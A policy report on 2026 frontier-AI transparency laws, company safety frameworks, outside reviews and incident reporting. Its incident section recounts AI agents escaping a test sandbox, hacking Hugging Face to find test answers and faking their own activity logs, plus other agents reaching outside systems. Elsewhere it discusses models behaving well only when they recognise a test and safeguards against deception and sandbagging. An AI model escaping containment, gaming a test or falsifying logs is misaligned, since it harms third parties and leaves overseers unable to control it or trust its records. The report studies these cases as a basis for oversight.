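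The disclosure statement is mostly work for lawyers and compliance staff. It lists the company's names, addresses and major owners, along with three people who will answer questions from the government. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement, and the office can charge $1,000 for each day it is missing. Large developers also share the cost of running the office. Illinois copied this arrangement but requires developers to renew the statement every year.

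Lawyers disagree about when transparency reporting starts in Illinois. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gives the date as 1 January 2028. The act as published by the Illinois General Assembly applies that date only to the framework and the audit. It sets no separate date for the model report, which therefore seems to be due from 1 January 2027, like the act's other requirements. The confusion is understandable because a large developer's report must summarize assessments made under a framework that Illinois will not require until 2028. These companies already need a framework for California, and a cautious company would file its Illinois report in 2027.

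The Illinois act also calls for machine-readable summaries "to facilitate verification of model claims". That could let a researcher compare one company's reported results across many releases without copying them by hand. But the act doesn't prescribe a common set of tests, so comparing two companies may be no easier.

### The case for disclosure without a required standard

None of these laws sets a maximum level of risk. According to the legislative findings in SB 53, the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. This partly explains why California made reporting mandatory but left the practices to the companies.

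Scott Singer and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, defend this choice in *Trust but Verify* as a response to what they call an evidence dilemma. Governments that act too early may entrench policies that don't work, but waiting exposes society to serious risks. Disclosure gives governments evidence on which to base later rules. California's early decisions, such as how much detail to expect in a framework, will affect how good that evidence is.

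Anthropic's experience supports the argument. When the tests in its policy went out of date, the company could rewrite the policy, but a legislature that had written the same tests into a statute would have had to pass a new bill.

States have options besides disclosure and fixed tests. New York's original ban on dangerous deployments, for example, would have limited outcomes without specifying tests. Governor Hochul's complaint about specificity applies to that approach, since a company could not easily know in advance which risks were too great. Fixed tests, meanwhile, become outdated. Disclosure laws avoid both problems by having each company set its own standard, which is also the main objection to them.

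Singer and colleagues accept that more legislation should follow SB 53. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Some contributors have since joined organizations with a stake in such legislation: Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar went to Anthropic; Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, to OpenAI; and Michael Chen to Cal OES. They did the work before moving, and the report discloses this, but most people who understand the law well have close ties to the companies or the regulator.

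### Too weak, or too many

A company can comply fully with SB 53 by publishing a poor framework and following it. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues compared scored poorly, and the California law does not require better ones. The legislators seem to have known this. They wrote that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking due care, but did not include a duty of care in the act. The complaint that the EU code relies on companies' own declarations applies more strongly to SB 53, which gives officials no express power to test a model.

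Illinois's audit addresses part of this objection, because an outsider will check whether the company did what it promised. But the auditor has to judge compliance and internal controls, and a company can comply more easily if it promises less.

A separate Illinois bill, as introduced, would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, on conditions that included publishing a safety protocol. The three acts instead add their duties to those under other laws, so a company that publishes even an excellent framework can still be sued under those laws if its model hurts someone.

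Other critics object to having several state laws. Skadden calls them an "emerging patchwork", and the law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), describes New York's law as another unique standard that conflicts with the Trump administration's push for a single federal law. From 2027, one false statement could bring penalties in all three states, totaling up to $3 million for a first violation and $7 million for a repeat.

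Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) takes the opposite view, calling the three laws "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard. Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that supporters in Illinois meant to create such a standard. This view seems closer to the truth for frameworks and model reports, because the lists of subjects are almost identical and a company will probably publish one document for the whole country. Compliance staff still have to keep track of three recipients, two incident deadlines and two renewal cycles. That is tedious, but a company with $500 million in revenue can afford to hire someone to do it. The objection that the laws form a patchwork would become stronger if New York used its rulemaking power heavily, or if a dozen more states passed laws without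 copying the definitions.

### Where federal preemption stands

A federal law can override, or preempt, state law, and SB 53 expressly gives way where that happens. By late November 2026 Congress had passed no such law for frontier developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a year of attempts by other means:

- In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain federal broadband money.
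- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules impliedly preempt conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act.

Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to do this. Butler's argument about the order is strong, because a task force can only sue, and a judge would have to agree with it. No court has decided the question. Colorado replaced its act in May, before any judge had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department. The pressure may therefore have had some effect without a legal victory, although Illinois passed its law two months later despite the administration's opposition.

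The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. Their June draft would have preempted state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Those areas cover most of what the three state acts require. The bill's effect could depend heavily on how "new" is interpreted, especially in Illinois, where the framework and audit duties are already law but don't begin until 2028.

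On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected people more than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January, so this version has better prospects than it had in June. It leaves open who would decide which law is more protective, and whether they would compare the laws clause by clause or as a whole. If the federal act required incident reports within 72 hours, for example, California's 15-day deadline would be weaker, but SB 53 might still have the stronger rule on redactions. The New York act and most of the Illinois act take effect on 1 January 2027, and companies have to prepare their filings as if neither will be preempted.

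## How companies write and approve frameworks and model reports, 2026

On 19 December 2025, thirteen days before the deadline, Anthropic published the framework that SB 53 required. It was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic wrote a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, rather than adapting its existing safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and it kept both. OpenAI did much the same five months later.

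### Why Anthropic keeps two frameworks

The compliance framework describes how Anthropic assesses and limits the risks of cyberattacks, AI sabotage, losing control of a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It sets out capability tiers for these risks and explains the company's safeguards, how it protects model weights, and how it responds to incidents. Much of the framework comes from practices Anthropic had followed for years. Anthropic says the new framework is for SB 53 and other regulations. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and reflects what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law.

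Anthropic probably has another reason for keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from its SB 53 framework, though it does not give it. If the policy were the framework, California could enforce every ambitious commitment in it, and Anthropic would have to publicly justify each of its frequent revisions. Keeping the policy separate lets researchers change it as quickly as their tests change. Anthropic could also break a promise in the policy without necessarily breaking the law.

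*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints in which Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, calls the compliance framework a weaker alternative with "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". For internal use, SB 53 only requires a framework to describe the company's approach, so Calvin could be right even if the document complies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied at length and, in Mowshowitz's summary, defended both the compliance framework and the February rewrite as necessary for flexibility.

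That defense is persuasive for test methods, which do go out of date, but less so for internal use. A promise to assess every model before most employees can use it would not need rewriting each year, and Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes a review it already has at that stage. Anthropic also wrote in December that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their transparency practices. That is true of practices in a company's legal framework, but Anthropic's promise to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was acceptable was in its voluntary policy. Calvin also complains that the February version dropped this promise.

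### OpenAI and the other developers

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect (OpenAI, 2026). Until then its Preparedness Framework had presumably served as the California framework, and critics treated it that way. The new document is both OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the longer framework that the EU code requires.

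The two OpenAI documents overlap but differ in scope. The Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, and it applies regardless of how much computing power was used to train a model. The governance framework adds harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, though OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory. It covers released models and, "in some cases", models used only internally, where the danger is that a model gets around oversight. This wording is close to the statute's, and a lawyer probably chose it for that reason.

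OpenAI's legal department runs the process for changing the company's governance framework and decides which changes are required. Seven officers or groups may propose a change, including the Safety Advisory Group, the chief information security officer and the general counsel. Material changes go to the board's safety committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes them with reasons within 30 days. The framework does not make clear whether either board has to approve them.

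The other large developers did not need a second document, because SB 53 allows a company to build on its existing framework. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI had all published frameworks or drafts by February 2025. Internal governance is one of the ten subjects that California requires. Microsoft and Meta had already specified who makes the final decision, but Google DeepMind and xAI had not specified who would approve a given release.

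All four descriptions might have satisfied a law that only requires a company to describe its approach. From January 2027, New York will require a detailed account, and the early texts from Google DeepMind and xAI would be harder to defend there.

### A model report at an invented company

The example below shows how a test result becomes a published sentence. It is set at Larkfield, the invented developer, and includes real practices where Anthropic or OpenAI has described them.

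Larkfield's framework requires stronger safeguards once a model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks. Engineers ran 300 attempts. According to the log, the model succeeded in 93 and failed in 166, and the other 41 ended when the testing software crashed.

The safety team has to turn these results into a score. The score is 31% if it counts the crashes as failures and 36% if it leaves them out. If the model would have solved all 41 that crashed, the true figure is 45%, which is over the threshold. The first draft of the model report gives 36% and does not mention the crashes. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. By that standard, Larkfield would add the stronger safeguards now.

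Next, the company's own staff challenge the results. A researcher who did not run the tests notices that most of the crashes happened during the longest tasks and asks the team for a rerun. The model solves 22 of the 41 repeated tasks, which brings the total to 115 out of 300, or 38%.

Anthropic made its internal review unusually visible in October 2025, when it published a practice report on the risk of sabotage by its models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) names four authors and two internal reviewers, and Anthropic released the internal review alongside it. Anthropic's August 2026 report also contains a review by Claude, its own model. Claude can look for gaps in a very long argument at little cost, but how far people can trust Claude is one of the questions in that report.

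A lawyer at Larkfield reads the sentence "The model scored 38%, safely below our threshold" and asks what "safely" means. Five more successes would have put the model at 40%, so the team deletes the word. The lawyer then suggests cutting the new sentence about the crashes because it will invite questions. The researcher objects that nobody can judge the score without it. Under SB 53, that cut would not count as a redaction, so the company would not have to disclose it.

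The security team asks the lawyer to remove a commercial product's name from one log excerpt, because the model found an unpatched flaw in the product and publishing the name would help attackers. The lawyer removes the name, adds a note that the company withheld one product name for cybersecurity reasons, and stores the full text for five years.

The chief executive receives the report, the reviewer's comments and a one-page justification for accepting the risk. OpenAI writes a similar justification, including foreseeable conditions under which it may no longer hold. In Larkfield's, one such condition is someone raising the model's score above 40%. The chief executive approves the release. Compliance staff post the public report and send the confidential European version to the AI Office.

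Three months later an outside tester gives the model better tools, and it solves 44% of the tasks. Larkfield has to reassess the model and update its European report. SB 53 is less clear about correcting a model report after release, but if Larkfield kept quoting 38% without the new result, it could be making a misleading statement.

Companies sometimes revise their risk assessments. OpenAI first thought its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. After more tests, it announced that the model did. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic changed an earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons to a worse one after finding an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests.

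The table shows who would do each job at Larkfield. The last column marks what comes from company documents.

| Item | Drafts | Checks | Approves | Keeps | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test logs | Engineers | Safety team | Nobody | Research department | Invented |
| Assessment of capabilities and safeguards | Staff who test the model | A senior advisory group | Chief executive or delegate | Safety team | OpenAI, except the keeper |
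| Internal objections | Employees who did not write the report | The report's authors | Nobody; the chief executive and the officer for the safety policy read them | Compliance staff | Anthropic, except the checker and keeper |
| Justification for accepting the risk | Safety team | The advisory group, with outside experts if needed | Chief executive | Compliance staff | OpenAI for the checks; the rest invented |
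| Public version and redaction notes | Safety team and a lawyer | Security staff | General counsel | Legal department | Invented |
| Filing with the AI Office | Compliance staff | Legal department | Chief executive | Compliance staff | Invented |
| Correction after release | Safety team | The original reviewers | Chief executive | Compliance staff | Invented |
| Change to the legal framework | Any of seven officers or groups | Legal department | Unclear; two boards see material changes | Public changelog | OpenAI |

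OpenAI's governance framework does not assign anyone to keep the first seven items. In practice this could matter more than who drafts them. An auditor who wants to know why 36% became 38% needs the log, the objection and both drafts, which at Larkfield are in three departments.

### Safety cases, and the reviews before release

A model report is due at release, after the company has spent months training the model and often using it. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal would move the main written argument much earlier, before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally the argument would be a safety case like those Google DeepMind's councils review, but OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration. It concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

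After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A review just before release would have come too late, so OpenAI had a practical reason to require the safety argument earlier. The Preparedness Framework already required safeguards during development for a model at the "Critical" level, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it. A safety case would add a written argument that those safeguards were good enough, and OpenAI wants one for every frontier run of this kind.

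OpenAI's initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and how to investigate misalignment, meaning behavior that conflicts with the developers' intentions. In November, the company described how it handles three stages, with a review before each move to the next.

- During research, it contains the model. Training runs without an internet connection, monitoring stops a job automatically if the model reaches the internet, and staff can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports.
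- During staff use, it tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely.
- After release, it also has to protect against misuse by a very large number of strangers.

The two reviews have to cover different risks. A model could be safe for customers, who see only a chat window, but dangerous to a company that lets it edit its own training code. It could also be safe for staff to use but dangerous to release, since employees are less likely than strangers to ask for help with a weapon. The review before staff use is harder for outsiders to follow because it leads to no public model report, and Cal OES receives only a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk.

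The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report presents a structured argument based on eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims (Anthropic's *Risk Report*, 2026). The argument relies heavily on the third claim, that severe misalignment affecting a model's behavior in most situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If it had gone unnoticed, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

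Four sub-claims support the third claim. According to two, which draw on experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones, hidden misalignment is "unlikely". According to the other two, which draw on experiments with deliberately bad training and on how Anthropic trained these models, it is "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into "very unlikely" is reasonable if the four are largely independent, but they may not be. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and a model that behaves well only when it notices a test could undermine several of the sub-claims at once. Readers can raise this objection only because Anthropic wrote out the argument in steps.

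Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, doubts that companies are ready for outsiders to verify such arguments. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies do not make structured, standardized claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and that nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Anthropic's numbered claims meet part of this objection, but "somewhat unlikely" has no agreed numerical meaning, so careful readers could accept the same claim and still disagree about the risk.

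### The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI

The first public dispute over whether a company had followed its framework began within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity, meaning it could enable significant harm.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore California law. The group argued that a "High" cybersecurity rating required special safeguards against a misaligned model, one that might deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

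OpenAI denied any violation. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity skill with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. According to the company, GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous", but it had explained its reading in the system card it published with the model.

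The Midas Project answered that an older, less capable OpenAI model already led the world on tests of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Calvin, who had read the documents, did not find them ambiguous. Nolan also reports that OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

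OpenAI published both the rating and its interpretation of the rule, and nothing here shows that it misreported a test result. In its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), it also disclosed that it was treating the model as "High" for biology and that the model did not reach that level for AI self-improvement. But readers of the framework learned about the autonomy condition from a document released with the model, when it was too late to object. If the condition was new, OpenAI may have owed the public an amended framework and a justification. If OpenAI had always intended the condition, it had published a rule that outsiders could not apply correctly.

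California's attorney general could have settled whether the release complied, either by suing or by announcing that it did. When Nolan asked in February, the office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

Since May, OpenAI's governance framework has served as its framework under SB 53, so a similar dispute over the Preparedness Framework might fall outside the duty to follow one's own framework. OpenAI writes that the two documents together describe its practices, and a prosecutor could try to use that statement to argue otherwise. Still, a company can reasonably conclude from the Midas case that keeping detailed promises out of the document the state enforces is safer.

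### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Outsiders seldom see both what a company knew and what it published, but METR has done so repeatedly at Anthropic. It received both the redacted and unredacted drafts of the October 2025 pilot sabotage risk report, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It published four more reviews in 2026.

| Published in 2026 | Subject | What METR worked from | Main finding |
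| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other material | The evidence was mostly clear, but some of the analysis could improve |
| May | Risk from AI that automates research, in the February report | Additional material that was not public | The report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low |
| October | Risk of misalignment, in the August report | The internal report alone | The risk was probably low, but the methods could not confidently rule out misalignment |
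| November | Risk from AI that automates research, in the August report | The private report and extensive internal data | The risk was low, but Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold |

In the first two cases, Anthropic prepared changes during the review. METR (2026) reviewed versions of the sabotage report dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected the public text to change to match the later one. For the February Risk Report, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review. Even the updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found the support inadequate, so outside review can improve a document without making its conclusion convincing.

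The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, without the wider access that the company has since given METR's staff. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only small changes to the text, none of which altered a conclusion. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm. It gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

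The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Each published sentence may have been true, but the omissions gave outsiders a better impression of the monitoring than METR got from the full report.

METR had far more information for the November reviews. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with its researchers between 12 August and 29 October, though it could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been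 surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report on this point. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a doubling. In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators.

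The public sentence matched the company's best estimate, so it was accurate in a narrow sense. But a reader would hardly have guessed that 1.97 was among the figures behind it, or that Anthropic thought a factor above two was plausible. This matters because the early warning threshold concerns this kind of acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had by 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Readers did not see that assessment until 5 November, 113 days after the date it concerned. At a pace of one major release every 110 days, the next model would already have been out.

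Anthropic accepted much of the criticism. Sam McCandlish, who is again its Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

### What companies redact

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

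This was a change from February and March, when METR ran a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it notes. The difference in subject matter probably explains much of the change. A company can describe how it monitors its agents without revealing much that competitors want, but evidence about what makes research faster is valuable to all of them.

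Anthropic's reason for the November redactions deserves some weight, because helping other companies move faster could increase the risk METR was examining. But a company that only wanted to protect a commercial lead would give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell which motive applies without seeing the material. SB 53's redaction rules do not help much here because they apply only to documents the law requires developers to publish, which do not include METR's reviews. The description of what was redacted exists because of METR's own terms with the company.

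### Whether lawyers make the documents better

A lawyer who asks a researcher to support each claim will usually make a document more accurate. Removing the word "safely" improved Larkfield's report. The Midas dispute is a good argument for more and earlier legal review. In January, a lawyer could have compared the framework with the planned safeguards and asked OpenAI's researchers what the rule meant. The company could then have published the answer before the release.

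The evidence on candor is more mixed. Anthropic has published much that an overly cautious lawyer would have cut. Judging from the contents list in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*, its August report discloses the classifier gap, several training mistakes and a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. Anthropic has also corrected itself in other documents. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case of unauthorized access to the three the company had disclosed in July. Staff had found the fourth case while collecting transcripts for METR.

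The public sentence about research speed suggests the opposite, although nothing public shows that a lawyer wrote or edited it. A researcher could easily have shortened the private version for a general audience, or a manager could have worried about competitors. The wording is what one would expect if the reviewer asked only whether anyone could prove it false. A lawyer who also asked whether a reader of the private report would find the public one misleading would probably have restored the missing uncertainty. SB 53 gives lawyers a reason to ask that second question, because it bans misleading statements as well as false ones.

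Legal review probably harms the promises in a framework more than the results in a model report, because omitting an existing result carries some legal risk and never making a promise carries none. Anthropic and OpenAI now each have one document for the regulator and another for their own ambitions. This may help researchers write frankly in the second document, but it also puts the most demanding commitments there, where the company can change them with the least explanation.

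## How incidents are recorded and reported, 2026

A company can spend months preparing a model report, but an incident record usually starts with an alert or a complaint that nobody understands yet. Staff have to find out what happened while they decide whom to tell, and a legal deadline may already be running.

### From the first alert to a corrected model report

The laws let each company decide who handles an incident. The table shows a division of responsibility that would suit most frontier developers, based on what each group knows. It also lists a likely failure at each step.

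| Step | Who leads | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Engineers or security staff on call | They file the event as an ordinary fault |
| Preserving logs | Security staff | Routine deletion removes the evidence |
| Severity rating | Safety and security staff together | Each team rates only the part it understands |
| Decision on reporting | Lawyers | They hear about the event too late |
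| First report | Compliance staff | They wait for a cause that nobody has found yet |
| Root-cause analysis | Engineers and the safety team | They fix the technical flaw without asking why nobody caught it |
| Updates | Compliance staff | Investigators learn something new and don't pass it on |
| Closure | The risk owner, with the agreement of an executive outside research | The risk owner closes the file alone |
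| Changes to the model report | Safety team | Nobody tells the report's authors |

OpenAI outlines its incident procedure in its Frontier Governance Framework. The company may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, rate its severity and notify the relevant teams. Response teams then contain the problem and look for its cause. The company also analyzes whether it has to report the incident, but the framework does not name the person or team that decides this.

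OpenAI has a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents, which may cover some reportable events. Presumably, a theft of model weights by outside hackers would be handled first under the cybersecurity plan, and a case of a model deceiving its developers under the safety plan. A model hacking its way out of a test falls under both, so the two teams need to agree early who keeps the main file.

OpenAI detected two of its own incidents in 2026 at very different speeds. In July, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, it was testing its models' hacking ability with the usual safety filters off. The test environment could reach the internet only through a service that fetched software packages. The models found a flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face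 because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test.

OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity as early as May, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nathan Calvin of Encode told the site that the company seemed to have "continued business as usual" despite the warning signs. If he is right, the people who saw the activity did not get word of it to anyone with the authority to stop the tests.

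In September, an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network filtering and reached a public chatbot service. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to the Beijing newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run. But outside reviewers have found gaps in companies' internal monitoring, so some incidents may go unrecorded.

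Once staff know about an incident, they have to protect the logs from routine deletion and sometimes from the model itself. In the July breach, agents faked parts of their activity logs, according to a METR investigation described by Mission Local. A company therefore needs a second set of records, such as network traffic, on machines the model cannot reach. Old logs can also reveal incidents that nobody noticed at the time. In July and August, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which its models had reached real outside systems. 北京商报 reports that a testing partner's environment had a misconfigured network and that two of the affected companies did not know what had happened until Anthropic told them.

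Engineers use the severity rating to decide how urgently to act, but lawyers have to decide separately whether the law requires a report. OpenAI's safety plan uses definitions "optimized for operational decision-making", which cover more than the laws do. This is sensible because staff can respond without waiting for a legal opinion. But incidents rated low severity should still go to the lawyers, since an event can be easy to fix and still be reportable.

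Once OpenAI finds an incident reportable, it plans to gather the information for its report from the investigation and remediation. California's 15-day deadline will often leave enough time for that, but with a 72-hour deadline, compliance staff might have to file while investigators are still working.

OpenAI's framework treats a written retrospective as optional, but the September incident shows why one is useful. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. OpenAI could therefore fix the network filtering without redesigning its monitoring, although it had to ask why its safety case had relied on the filtering. It has since added blocks in two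 independent layers and will start a new training run instead of resuming the old one.

### Which events count

SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines four kinds of critical safety incident. These should largely determine what is reportable in New York and Illinois too. The EU code instead classifies serious incidents by the harm that a model's involvement directly or indirectly led to. The table compares the two approaches, using Zacherl's copy of the code.

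| Event | California, largely followed by New York and Illinois | EU code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone gains access to, changes or steals model weights | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury | Reportable within 5 days as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| A catastrophic risk comes about | Reportable if harm results | Depends on the harm |
| The developer loses control of a model | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | Depends on the harm |
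| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to bring out this behavior | No category of its own |
| A model carries out a cyberattack | Only if it fits one of the four kinds above | Within 5 days, if the breach is serious |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Only if it fits one of the four kinds | Within 2 days |
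| A person dies | Only if it fits one of the four kinds | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Only if it fits one of the four kinds | Within 15 days |

The approaches differ most for events in which nobody gets hurt. If someone stole model weights and spent months planning an attack, California would not require a report until somebody was injured. California's law is broader than the EU code on deception. It covers a model that deceives its developer in a dangerous way even if no harm follows, whereas a company following the EU code might treat the same event as a near miss. A near miss can be a reason to update the model report but has no reporting deadline.

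The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 covered the theft or escape of model weights even if no one was injured, as long as the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Before that rule took effect, the March 2026 amendments replaced it with a much narrower one.

A signatory might dispute the EU code's category for cybersecurity breaches because the code relies on the AI Act's definitions. The Act defines a serious incident by its harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment, and does not mention stolen weights. That argument might help a company in court, but the company would still be ignoring a deadline it had agreed to.

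At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that the July breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under California's definition. The two kinds of incident that require death or bodily injury clearly did not apply, and nothing suggests catastrophic damage. It is less clear whether the breach counts as deception. The law excludes only tests designed to get a model to deceive its developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, although KQED reports that the law expressly excludes this sort of test.

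The finding that agents had faked parts of their logs became public in late August, after Snow's testimony. Officials would still have had to decide whether the deception showed materially increased catastrophic risk, and they could reasonably have decided that it did not. But a company that decides early not to report an incident should reconsider when it learns of a finding like this.

Under the EU code, the breach would be easier to classify as a serious cyberattack. The main dispute is whether the EU rules cover models during testing. Commitment 9, the code's section on incidents, applies "along the entire model lifecycle". KQED quotes OpenAI as saying the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in Europe, it would be harder to dismiss the incident as pure research.

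### How the deadlines work

Under the enacted text, California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the critical safety incident, although an analysis for the California State Assembly describes it as starting with the incident itself. A developer that learns more may file an amended report but doesn't have to. A mistaken early account could therefore remain in the state's files, although a careful lawyer would correct it.

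The developer has a shorter deadline of 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, if a critical safety incident is about to put people in danger of being killed or seriously hurt. As written, this rule covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. If terrorists stole model weights but had not yet hurt anyone, the rule would not apply even if an attack seemed imminent, though any sensible company would still call the police.

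New York and Illinois give companies 72 hours to report an incident, and in Illinois a reasonable belief that one has occurred is enough to start the period. Under the EU code, the period starts when a company becomes aware that its model was involved, and the company must report if it reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

The EU code deals with early uncertainty by splitting the report into stages. Except in exceptional circumstances, the initial report has to cover:

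- when the incident started and ended, at least approximately;
- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- which model was involved;
- what evidence there is of the model's role;
- what the company has done or plans to do;
- what it recommends that the authorities do.

Companies provide this information to the best of their knowledge and record what they don't yet know. They file an updated report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report is due within 60 days after that. It adds a root cause analysis, including the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. It also describes related patterns, such as earlier near misses.

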